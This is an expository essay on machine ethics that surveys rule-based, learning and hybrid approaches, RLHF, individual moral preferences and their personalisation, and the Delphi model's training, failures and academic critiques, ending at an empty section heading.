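# Learned machine ethics and individual moral preferences

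## Machine ethics and how machines learn moral judgments

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that took shape in the mid-2000s. Its researchers try to build systems that take moral considerations into account when making decisions. Most early systems followed moral rules that people had written by hand. Many newer ones learn from examples of moral judgments or from rewards for good behaviour. Critics object that such learning can reproduce the norms most people share but cannot discover what a particular person believes is right. Whether they are correct depends a good deal on how the system learns.

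The moral decisions a machine faces can be quite small. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, gives the example of a system that looks after an elderly person at home. The system must decide how often and how insistently to remind her to drink or take her medicine, and how long to wait before alerting her relatives if she has not moved for a while. Her autonomy, her privacy, her health and her family's worries all bear on these decisions, and they conflict. Designers cannot avoid the problem by having the machine do nothing in doubtful cases, because a decision not to act has a moral side too, as Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*.

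### Artificial moral agents

An artificial moral agent is a system that represents morally relevant information and chooses between actions by moral criteria. Most writers define the term using the philosopher James Moor's 2006 classification of four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent merely has effects that matter morally. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which replaced child jockeys. An implicit ethical agent has safe or honest behaviour built into its design but no representation of safety or honesty, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents moral information and uses it to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and computes a move. Full ethical agents, so far only humans, can also justify their judgments, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (their thoughts are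 about things).

Researchers in machine ethics mostly aim to build explicit agents. Misselhorn argues that such a system can be a moral agent in a functional sense, because it has internal states that act as beliefs and desires in producing its actions, though it is neither conscious nor morally responsible for them. Others think even this claims too much, and Tolmeijer and colleagues write "ethical machine" instead of "agent". This disagreement matters little for whether a machine can learn somebody's moral preferences, since a system could in principle predict what a person thinks right, and act accordingly, without having an inner life.

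### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach divided the ways of building such systems into three categories, which the field still uses.

In a **top-down approach**, designers give the machine moral principles and it applies them to cases. For example, a home robot from 2017 scores each possible response to a food order from −5 to 5 on each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, adds up the scores and picks the response with the highest total.

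In a **bottom-up approach**, a machine learns moral behaviour from examples or feedback, without being given principles. For example, Marcello Guarini's 2006 neural network learned to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable.

In a **hybrid approach**, the designers fix a framework of values and the machine learns how to specify or weigh them. MedEthEx, a 2006 system that advises health workers, starts from standard principles of biomedical ethics and learns from an ethicist's verdicts how to balance them when they conflict.

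Rule-based and learning systems have roughly opposite weaknesses. People who write rules cannot foresee every situation, and a principle such as "do no harm" is too general to settle a specific decision, such as one about pills at bedtime. A learning system can at least return an answer in a new situation, but its behaviour is hard to predict, and it is hard to reconstruct how it reached a decision. For this reason, Misselhorn thinks bottom-up systems should be kept in tightly controlled laboratory conditions. Hybrid systems are meant to combine the strengths of both approaches, but she considers them still at an early stage.

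The approaches overlap. In their survey *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) list one system from 2009 as both top-down and hybrid because it places a neural network inside an agent that reasons with explicit beliefs and goals. They acknowledge that another reader might classify some of the systems differently, so counts of systems under each approach depend partly on judgment.

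### How a network learns from labelled judgments

Supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, needs examples labelled with the right answer. For example, the people preparing the data might label the phrase "reading your sister's diary without asking" as "wrong".

The program first turns the words into numbers, which pass through a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes a transformed version of the sum to the next layer. The last layer produces a prediction, such as a 40% probability that the label is "wrong". Since the label is "wrong", the ideal output was 100%, and a formula turns the shortfall into a single number, the error. For every weight in the network, the training program then computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a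 little in the direction that lowers it. Given the same phrase again, the network might now output 43%. The program repeats this process, making a small correction each time, over thousands or millions of examples. Deep learning means doing this with a network of many layers.

The researchers then test the network on examples they held back from training. If it does well on those, it has learned regularities that apply to new cases, rather than just memorising the old ones. Nobody has to state a moral principle, and the network does not produce one, because what it has learned is spread across its weights. At this stage, moral information enters only through the labels. The network cannot distinguish one person's view from another's unless the designers record who gave each label and include that information in the input.

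A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, goes through two rounds of this training. In the first, called pretraining, developers use an enormous quantity of text to train the network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. Nobody needs to label anything, since the text supplies each right answer. The steps are the same as before: predict, measure the error, adjust the weights. To get good at this, a network must learn a great deal about grammar and facts, and also about how people talk about right and wrong, because so much of what people write is praise, blame, advice and complaint.

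In fine-tuning, the developers carry on training the same network on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The weights start from where pretraining left them, so a few thousand moral judgments can have an effect that they could never have on a network starting from random weights. (How few would do for a single person is a harder matter.)

The datasets available for moral fine-tuning are large compared with one person's experience. Zhong and colleagues describe SCRUPLES, which has 32,000 real-life situations, and Moral Stories, which has 12,000 short narratives from crowd workers. ETHICS covers several ethical theories, and its creators dropped the scenarios on which their workers tended to disagree. That is a sensible way to get clean data, but it also removes the cases where people's values differ.

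The best-known product of this line of work is Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned in 2021 on a large collection of everyday moral judgments. Users could type in a situation and get a verdict. Its verdicts largely matched those of human judges, but Delphi also drew heavy criticism, partly because rewording a question could change the verdict.

### Learning from rewards and from human feedback

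In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards rather than correct answers. It acts, receives a reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. The *state* is the situation the program is in, an *action* is something it can do there, the *reward* is the number it receives afterwards, and the *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training improves the policy by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as possible over time.

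Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in their systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found researchers testing ethical reinforcement learning on small problems. In one, a program must learn to play "vegan" Pac-Man, where eating ghosts counts as unethical. The state is the layout of the maze and everything in it, and an action is a move in some direction. If the designers deduct points for every ghost eaten, the program should learn a policy that scores well without eating ghosts. In another, the "public civility game", rubbish blocks the program's path, and it must learn to carry the rubbish to a bin rather than throw it at the other players.

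Designers have to choose the rewards in such games, and those rewards contain most of the moral content. In the review's table, 22 papers build ethics into the reward function, far more than use any other component. An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the program observes an expert's behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. Designers then don't have to assign a number to every good and bad deed, but they do need an expert whose behaviour they are happy for the program to copy.

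Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines rewards with the supervised training described above, and it has done more than any game to bring moral learning into ordinary use. The developers start with a language model that they have pretrained and usually fine-tuned. They have it produce two or more answers to the same request, and human evaluators mark which answer they prefer. The developers then use supervised learning on these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people tend to choose. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward in place of the evaluators' judgments. The state is the conversation so far, each action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the language model itself.

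The evaluators need no moral theory for this and only have to click on the better answer. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a 2025 position paper by Vishwanath and Slavkovik, describes the result as a way of collecting overlapping consensus, meaning the part of people's values on which they agree. This may slightly overstate the agreement, because in the basic version of the method, one reward model learns from everybody's clicks together and has to return a single score even where the evaluators disagreed.

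### From rules to learning

Two of the first machine ethics systems, from 2004 and 2005, were named Jeremy and W.D., after the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and W. D. Ross. To use Jeremy, a person entered each possible action, who would be affected, and roughly how much pleasure or displeasure each of them could expect and how likely it was. The program then calculated which action had the greatest net pleasure. This method was transparent but involved no learning.

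Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed this first period and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Most were top-down, and slightly under 25% were hybrids. Logical reasoning was the most common technique. Only about 10% of the papers (five, by the survey's classification) relied on learning alone, and two of those used reinforcement learning.

Four years later, Vishwanath and colleagues searched for work on reinforcement learning and machine ethics published before January 2024 and found 605 results. It is unclear how many passed their screening, because they give 62 papers in the introduction and 48 in the methods section. By either count, the literature on reinforcement learning alone was about as large as the earlier survey had found for all of machine ethics. The number of papers per year rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

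Some of that contrast comes from how the two groups searched. The 2020 survey looked for implementations of explicit ethical theories, which tilts the sample towards hand-written rules. The 2024 review also included papers on "value alignment", a term from the neighbouring field of AI alignment. Researchers in that field try to make AI systems behave as people intend, and they tend to start from human values rather than moral philosophy. Still, a jump from two papers to around fifty is hard to explain by search terms alone.

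The survey by Zhong and colleagues gives a third, less dramatic view. It covers all methods and is meant to be representative, not complete. It gives no totals, but a count of the entries in its overview of decision methods yields 32 top-down, 12 bottom-up and 8 hybrid, with one system entered twice. By this count, top-down systems still outnumber the other two kinds combined, and 25 of the 32 are logic-based.

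Of the 40 entries from before 2020, however, 27 are top-down and 8 bottom-up, while of the 12 from 2020 onwards, 5 are top-down, 4 bottom-up and 3 hybrid. Twelve entries that the surveyors picked as illustrations cannot establish a trend, but they are consistent with the reinforcement learning review. Learning has grown alongside the older methods without replacing them. Some early programs also used examples, such as Truth-Teller, from 1994, which compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

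One practical reason for the growth of bottom-up approaches is that they are easier to evaluate. Nearly half of the top-down papers that Zhong and colleagues examined include no evaluation, whereas most of the bottom-up papers do include one, since a learning system comes with a data set to test it against. The usual test is agreement with human judgments. Zhong and colleagues are wary of relying on data when the ethical stakes are high, and would rather use it in those cases to supplement explicit principles or as a last resort.

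Very few of these systems, old or new, let users influence their moral judgments. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that almost all the machines in their survey were designed on the assumption that the user could not influence the output, and fewer than 17% let the user give feedback. When Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed whose ethics each reinforcement learning system was meant to follow, they found that most papers did not specify. The others named sources such as the designer, an expert demonstrator or a human teammate, and only two papers left the choice to the user. The reviewers found that option interesting but worried that so much customising might make a system tiresome to use.

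## Individual moral preferences and the argument that learning misses them

If machines gave their users a say, each user would contribute a moral preference. Researchers use that term for several different things. Here, an **individual moral preference** is what one person believes should be done in a morally charged situation where law and shared norms leave a choice. A situation is morally charged if the decision affects something of moral weight, such as somebody's health, dignity or fair treatment. A shared norm is a moral rule or judgment that most people in a population accept.

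*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses a narrower definition, which covers only choices that could seriously harm other people. That would leave out many of a home care robot's decisions, since the health at stake is mainly the user's own. Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, take the wider view that people can judge themselves right or wrong even when nobody else is involved. They belong to EXOSOUL, an Italian project to build software that deals with digital services on a person's behalf and respects her ethical preferences. In a pilot of their questionnaire, 88 people responded to thirteen everyday scenarios, and some of the answers help distinguish moral preferences from related concepts.

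### Tastes, norms, opinions and predictions

Someone with a moral preference thinks the other option would be worse in a way that calls for justification, whereas someone who prefers tea to coffee does not think drinking coffee would be wrong. The two kinds of preference can be hard to tell apart from outside because both can lead to the same choice. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that people may base their preferences on personal desires and prejudices rather than on values such as equality and justice.

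Shared norms settle some situations almost completely. When asked whether they would quietly raise their own college grades through an online system, 83 of the 88 respondents said no, so a machine that applied only the norm would rarely be wrong about a respondent's answer. Norms leave more room for disagreement in the scenario of a roommate who showers every day during water rationing. Seventy respondents would encourage him to change his habits and 18 would not.

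An individual moral preference is also about what the person herself, or a device acting for her, should do, rather than what others should do. A vegetarian might want her kitchen robot to refuse to cook meat without believing that her neighbour's robot should refuse too. By contrast, the Moral Machine, a well-known online experiment, asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid an accident, so their answers were about how cars in general should behave.

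Of these distinctions, researchers most often blur the last, between a moral preference and a prediction of behaviour. Alfieri and colleagues define moral preferences as people's "behavioural inclinations" in morally loaded contexts, and in their questionnaire they ask respondents what they would do. In one scenario, a daily reader of Wikipedia keeps seeing requests for a small donation. Only 10 of the 88 respondents said they would give. Some of the other 78 may well think they ought to, but a machine that had learned from their conduct would never donate on their behalf. Under the definition used here, their moral preference is what they think they ought to do.

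The questionnaire does go some way beyond behaviour, because respondents also rate from 1 to 5 how much four factors influenced each choice: consequences for others, consequences for themselves, personal experience and respect for the law. In a later paper from the same project, *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) also allow for lapses. They presume that when a kind person snaps at people in a stressful office, something has interfered with her kindness, not that she has stopped being kind. That seems right, but a machine would need more than behaviour to tell a lapse from a change of mind.

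### Hard and soft ethics

In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguished hard ethics from soft ethics, which helps to place these preferences. Hard ethics shapes or challenges law and binding rules, and it can require people to act against existing law. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do once they have complied, or, in Floridi's words as quoted by Donati and colleagues, "over and above the existing regulation, not against it". Donati and colleagues apply the distinction to a care robot with several patients. Hard ethics requires the robot to keep all of them safe, while soft ethics covers how it adapts to each one.

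*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) gives a more everyday example of the same structure. A driver may want to get home as fast as possible, but she can act on that preference only within the limits that laws and social norms place on her speed.

The EXOSOUL researchers have changed Floridi's terms somewhat. For Floridi, soft ethics still concerns what one ought to do. Donati and colleagues extend it to the freedom to choose among permitted actions according to one's own priorities, and Alfieri and colleagues include people's aspirations and desires, which covers many tastes. Both papers keep Floridi's idea that hard ethics may help to shape the law, but in the systems they describe it mainly serves to ensure compliance with laws and accepted ways of behaving. An individual moral preference has to stay within what law and shared norms allow, as the researchers require, and be about what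 should be done, as Floridi requires.

The boundary of soft ethics is not always clear. In *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) describe ripe fruit in a private park with the gate open and nobody around, and ask whether the respondent would "steal some". They classify a person who would, and who gives the law little weight, as "law defying". By Floridi's definition, defying the law is not soft ethics. The 2026 paper changes "steal some" to "grab one" and adds that many communities accept the practice.

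### A pill, a thermostat and a place in a queue

A patient at home refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. She understands the consequences, and the complications she risks are not very serious. Her carers must decide whether to accept her refusal or keep trying to persuade her. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) takes this case from the work of Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped to create MedEthEx. Their method scores each possible response from −2 to +2 on each of three duties. The first three columns of figures below are the Andersons' scores, and the totals are their sums.

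| Response | Respecting autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Total with equal weights | Total with autonomy counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Keep persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

With equal weights, trying to persuade the patient scores slightly higher than accepting her refusal. Acceptance scores higher once autonomy counts for more than one and a third times as much as each of the other duties. The facts of the case don't determine that weight, and the Andersons leave it to the intuitions of ethics experts. Patients will differ. One would want the robot to drop the subject, while another, who knows she gets stubborn when she is ill, would want it to persist. Each has an individual moral preference about the persuasion, not the antibiotic. If a patient refused the antibiotic only because it tasted foul, her refusal would express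 a non-moral preference, but how hard the robot may press her would still be a moral question.

Donati and colleagues also ask whether a digital assistant should lower the thermostat to save energy. A person may turn the heating down because she likes a cool room, because she is short of money, or because she thinks it wrong to waste energy. Only the last is a moral preference. A record of her thermostat settings would not show which reason she had, but these reasons can lead to different choices when circumstances change, for example when somebody else starts paying the bill.

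In their third example, the assistant has booked an early slot at a public office and could swap it for a later one held by a man in a wheelchair. No law requires the swap. Many people would think it kind, but few would call a refusal wrong, and it would inconvenience only the user, so this is a fairly pure case of soft ethics. The man also has tattoos. A user who would swap with anyone in a wheelchair except a tattooed man has a behavioural inclination in a morally loaded context, but it looks more like a prejudice than a moral view.

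### Why let machines follow such preferences

Personalisation means adapting a system's moral choices to one person's moral preferences. One motive for it is that machines already make choices that people used to make for themselves. Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues, in *Exosoul* (2022), complain that autonomous systems are free to make decisions that belong to each human being, and that regulation cannot cover every case. Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek (2023), in *Beyond Bias and Compliance*, add that compliance determines what is permissible but not what is good. Their paper is a company white paper for a product that lets users shape algorithms, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the distinction is sound.

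Misselhorn has a more philosophical argument, which starts from John Rawls. In 1993 Rawls listed six "burdens of judgment", reasons why people can think carefully and rationally about a moral question and still disagree:

- The evidence is complex and often conflicting.
- People who agree on the relevant considerations may weigh them differently.
- Moral concepts are sometimes vague and need interpretation.
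- How a person weighs evidence and values depends on her whole experience of life.
- Normative considerations can be incompatible with one another.
- Some values can often be realised only at the expense of others.

Rawls thought that even perfectly rational people would still hold different reasonable views, but he did not infer that moral questions have no right answers. Misselhorn derives from this persistent disagreement a moral right to make one's own moral decisions, which has special weight when a decision mainly affects the person making it.

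The inference needs an extra step, because disagreement among reasonable people does not show that each of them should get her way. Housemates who disagree about the heating, for example, have to compromise. The right is most convincing where no joint decision is needed, so it supports personalisation strongly for the pill but less strongly for a thermostat in a shared flat.

It also supports the charge that rules set by experts are paternalistic. The Andersons' program learned from experts' verdicts on 4 of 18 types of case and derived a principle that gave the correct answer, meaning the one the experts would give, for the other 14. Misselhorn doubts that anyone has moral expertise that could bind other people, and considers it paternalistic for experts alone to decide what matters in somebody's care. The Andersons have since tried to give public opinion some weight through crowdsourced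 data, but Misselhorn thinks this only adds the majority's view to the experts' and still gives the patient no say. If Misselhorn is right, the charge also applies to a neural network that learns from thousands of strangers.

Misselhorn (2019) argues in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* that moral decisions have to be justified in light of the concerns of the people they affect, and that asking those people is the least paternalistic way to find out what their concerns are.

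*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) extends the case to chatbots. Its central claim is that no principled method exists for combining everyone's preferences into one, so developers should adapt models to individuals, within universal standards and with a way for people to contest the result. Vishwanath and Slavkovik have similar misgivings about consensus, because somebody must decide which groups to include and people's values keep changing after a model is trained, but they instead suggest more moral theory, or agents that work out ethics from their environment.

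### Objections to personalisation

Some people's preferences are nasty. Misselhorn accepts that if offending or injuring people or animals would make a user happier, the system should disregard that preference. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* argues more generally that it is a fallacy to infer that something ought to be done merely from the fact that somebody prefers it.

Donati and colleagues reply that hard ethics sets the limits. They expect systems to have built-in constraints that no user can override, so a machine might record an unlawful preference but would not act on it. Stricter laws leave less room for personal preferences. Within those limits, they want the technology to be neutral and compare it to a free press, which people value regardless of what any one newspaper prints.

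This deals with the user who wants her robot to hurt someone, but not with the user who refuses to swap places with a tattooed man, which is legal. Donati and colleagues accept this as a drawback of their position and acknowledge that the outcome depends on how good the laws are. Their reply is reasonable up to a point, since people also act on lawful prejudices without machines. But a machine that does so for them, automatically and many times a day, might make matters worse.

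Hard ethics doesn't help with preferences that harm only the person who holds them. Poverty or oppression can lead people to expect too little, and philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. Misselhorn mentions old people who feel useless to society and believe they don't deserve certain treatments. A robot that followed such a preference would break no law. Misselhorn proposes discussing these views with the people concerned, in interviews or focus groups, before building anything on them. The designers would also start from a list of capabilities everyone is entitled to, such as bodily health. That is sensible, although it gives some authority back to whoever draws up the list.

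Another objection, which Misselhorn finds in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, is that autonomy should not come first in care. Every care relationship involves dependence and vulnerability. On this view, people who cling to what they see as their independence misunderstand what matters in care, and may even put their humanity and dignity at risk by relying on robots. Misselhorn replies that it is patronising to dismiss what these people want. In her view, nobody should have to use a care robot, but people who want one to help them stay at home have a genuine moral claim. Her reply covers only people who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, and she shares the worry that a robot could leave them isolated, since carers are often an old person's only company.

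Misselhorn proposes a "moral avatar", a robot that represents its user's moral character. Some readers of Kant may feel that handing moral decisions to a machine is itself a loss of autonomy. Misselhorn answers that the avatar would step in only where the user could not decide for herself, such as when she is about to forget her medicine.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose, then, that personalisation is worth having, at least for decisions that mainly concern the user. The argument that learning cannot provide it is scattered across the literature. Put together, it runs as follows:

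1. Systems trained on many people's moral judgments can reproduce shared norms.
2. Individuals depart from these norms, or fill the gaps in them, in ways that matter.
3. One person supplies too little data for such a system to learn her preferences.
4. Many moral situations are one-off, meaning that they do not recur in a form that allows a second try or a second observation.
5. The systems give no reasons that the person could check.

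Therefore, deep learning and reinforcement learning alone cannot personalise a machine's moral choices.

**Premise 1** is a concession, supported by evidence from Delphi, a language model that gives verdicts on everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, found that Delphi generalised well to situations it had not seen. For example, it could tell that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. They also report biases and inconsistencies, so "can reproduce" does not mean "always reproduces". Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of participants in the United States, so the norms it reproduces are those of a particular population.

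**Premise 2** would show that the system has the wrong target. It may have accurately learned what most people think, when the user wanted it to follow what she thinks. Average accuracy hides this failure. In another EXOSOUL scenario, the respondent learns of a lie that damages the reputation of someone she knows. Seventy-four people would tell the victim and 14 would not. A machine that always told the victim would agree with 84% of the respondents and fail the same 14 people every time.

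How much that matters depends on why they would keep quiet. On average, the 14 gave a weight of 4.4 out of 5 to consequences for themselves and 3.9 to consequences for others, so some may have been protecting themselves rather than acting on a moral view. Premise 2 requires departures based on moral views. Misselhorn and the EXOSOUL researchers assert that these exist, and the religious patient is a convincing example.

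**Premise 3** describes a statistical failure, in which the system has the right target but too few observations to learn it. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) states the problem most directly, noting that deep learning often needs millions of labelled examples, whereas humans learn from a few. *ApplE* (2025), a paper on modelling ethical decisions, also objects to machine learning's reliance on large amounts of data, but because such data contain biases and inconsistencies. Reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the feedback as well as the amount. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) points out that purely bottom-up methods need a well-specified learning signal, and one person's occasional approval or annoyance may not be one.

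More data or better methods could fix a failure of this kind, and there is already evidence against the simple claim that one person's answers provide too little data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes an experiment in which each respondent gave 20 example decisions about who should receive a kidney. A small neural network fitted to one person's examples predicted that person's other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when respondents could also be undecided. Large language models that saw the same examples in their prompts hardly improved. The experiment shows that how much data is enough depends on the method and the task. Because the task was narrow and the test cases closely resembled the examples, it does not show that 20 answers would be enough for a robot in somebody's home. The amount needed also depends on how stable the person's moral preferences are, since people may shift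 between moral principles as they learn, as *moral decision making on the fly* proposes.

The EXOSOUL project first tried sorting people into types, so that each person would need to supply only enough data to identify their type. Alfieri and colleagues used questionnaires on personality and ethical outlook to divide 317 young people into 210 "virtuous" and 107 "opportunist" ones. By 2023 the project had dropped the approach because it predicted behaviour poorly.

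**Premise 4** describes a problem separate from the shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. Even after answering ten thousand questions, a user could face a decision unlike any she was asked about, such as whether to tell her dying brother a family secret. The machine might fail to generalise from her earlier answers. If it learned from rewards, it could not try one answer, see how she reacted and do better next time. Nor could anyone test how often it was right about such cases.

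None of the works discussed so far states this premise, and Donati and colleagues start from something close to its opposite. They model situations that recur and resemble one another in some respect, and they assume that people act consistently across them. For example, they treat a broken ticket machine at the post office as one instance of "someone needs help". Premise 4 is true only if many situations cannot be grouped this way.

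**Premise 5** concerns acceptability, not accuracy. A system might predict a person's moral judgments perfectly and still be unacceptable because she cannot see why it does what it does. This is part of Misselhorn's objection to purely bottom-up systems in care. *ApplE* states that an adequate explanation of how a system resolved a dilemma would have to cover all the factors involved and show exactly where and why the decision deviated, and that current explanation methods do not meet this standard. If premise 5 were the only true premise, learned personalisation would be possible, but people would have good reason not to rely on it.

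None of these works contains all five premises. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* comes closest, combining premises 3 and 5 when it calls for machines that learn moral values from limited interaction and decide by explainable processes. However, it raises these two difficulties in order to offer a solution. *ApplE* reaches a conclusion similar to the argument's, that machine learning alone will not suffice for ethics, but it concerns ethics in general rather than one person's preferences. Misselhorn combines premises 2 and 5 and rejects purely bottom-up systems for care, but does not rely on a shortage of data.

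The assembled argument also has a gap. Even if other people's judgments are not enough to reveal what one person thinks (premises 1 and 2) and her own are too few (premise 3), the two together might be enough. What a system learns from other people could narrow down the plausible views so far that a few answers from her would settle the rest. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* proposes this, with a statistical model that infers an individual's values and the group's at the same time. To rule it out, the critic must add the premise that knowing how others judge helps very little in learning how she judges.

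## Whether learned systems supply universal norms or average judgments

The argument's first premise is that systems trained on many people's moral judgments can reproduce shared norms. Some researchers hope for more. Awad and colleagues (2018) used the phrase "the Path to Universal Machine Ethics" in the subtitle of their manuscript of *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, suggest that it may be possible to teach AI systems "moral universals". But "universal" can mean at least three things here.

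A norm is valid for everyone if even people who reject it ought to follow it. It is accepted by everyone if they all agree with it, which a survey could check. A model can also predict people's judgments well on average, but that result depends on the model and the people it was tested on. Validity, acceptance and accurate prediction don't guarantee one another. Most people in some societies once accepted slavery, and a model trained on their judgments would have predicted them well, but slavery was still wrong. Tests of learned systems mostly measure prediction, so claims about acceptance or validity need further support.

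### How Delphi learned shared norms

Delphi is the clearest attempt to teach a machine what people in general think is right. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. About 1.5 million come from the Social Chemistry collection, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from ETHICS.

The team used software to expand what people had written, so the 1.7 million examples are not all separate human judgments. For example, a crowdworker might have contributed the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". A program turned this into its opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and the team trained Delphi to agree with the original and disagree with the reversal. The program also varied grammar and punctuation and combined actions with different contexts. The original judgments came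 mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

The team started from an 11-billion-weight Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to have a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. The team then trained the model on the Norm Bank in four passes, which took about 72 hours. The finished system returns a short verdict such as "it's rude" and a label of positive, negative or discretionary, where discretionary means that the choice is up to the individual.

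Crowdworkers rated Delphi's answers to 1,000 situations held back from training. Three people rated each answer, and the majority approved 92.8% of them. The figure was 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, a model from 2023, both without example judgments in the prompt. Delphi also handled added context well. It answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

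One result suggests that much of this knowledge was already in the base model. Trained on 0.1% of the examples (at most about 1,700), Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy in an automatic version of the test. Training on the full set raised accuracy by only about six percentage points.

So Delphi predicts well on average, at least for the people who supplied and checked the judgments. It is hard to conclude more because the scoring uses a majority vote, which leaves out the evaluator who disagreed. In one of the automatic measures, the team also merged "discretionary" with "positive" because the boundary between them was often unclear. That is reasonable for testing whether Delphi can recognise wrongdoing, but discretionary situations are where individual moral preferences matter.

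### Where Delphi failed

Jiang and colleagues report that the public sent more than four million queries to the online demonstration. People soon found bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes one sequence in which the system judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to accept terms and conditions before asking a question.

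For a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of those concerning socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned how the world treats poor people as well as how it ought to treat them, and the small change in wording determined which of the two its answers reflected.

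Delphi's errors also followed a cultural pattern. Its verdict on eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", although many people there find the practice unclean and offensive.

The team then built two improved versions. For Delphi+, crowdworkers corrected Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and the corrections were added to the training data. The rejection rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other version, a hybrid, adds explicit rules to the learned model. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it breaks the phrase into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, and adds verdicts based on ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the overall judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions among these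 verdicts. The hybrid raised accuracy by 3.7 points on morally extreme trick questions and lowered it by 2 points on ordinary ones.

The team needed a standard from outside the data to count the rejected rights as errors. They assumed that everyone has all the rights in the Declaration and treated any disagreement as bias. This assumption seems good, but it is a claim about what is valid for everyone, which no number of crowdsourced judgments could have established.

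### The critique by Talat and colleagues

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), the best-known academic critique of Delphi, argues that the whole task is misconceived and that a system of this kind would be unsafe at any level of accuracy. It pays little attention to individual bad answers.

Some of their objections are about the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound health advice but not really a moral judgment. The descriptions of situations are also very short. A phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing, from whom and what happens next, and it is unclear how anyone could list in advance which details would matter. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on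 paper.

Their main objection is to the move from description to prescription. A perfectly trained model would give, for each situation, the same spread of judgments as a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it. This would contribute to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe. Delphi, however, returns "it's wrong". To call something wrong is to say that people shouldn't do it, so this output presents the average opinion as the correct one without any argument for doing so.

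Talat and colleagues compare pooling crowdworkers' moral judgments to a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight to estimate, but they deny that moral questions have a verifiable answer of that kind. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. They argue that moral views improve through debate and dissent, and that nobody can debate with a model or hold it responsible. The crowdworkers have no control over the model's new verdicts, and no single person holds the combined view.

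Jiang and colleagues answer several of these points in the 2025 paper. They say that Delphi predicts the judgments of participants in the United States, and that publishing those judgments does not mean endorsing them. They deliberately include social conventions because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between conventions and morality. They also appeal to Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later added that these judgments and principles of justice must correct each other. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the first half of this process and the hybrid as a step towards the second. They agree that it is not ready to guide anybody's daily decisions.

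This is a fair reply to the charge of mistaking popular opinion for moral truth, but it does less to address how the system presents its answers. The same paper still calls the Norm Bank a textbook for teaching machines and includes the soy milk verdict among its examples of good performance. A system that returned "about 80% of American crowdworkers would call this rude" would avoid much of the criticism and also show the user that some people disagree.

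### Right on average and wrong for the same people

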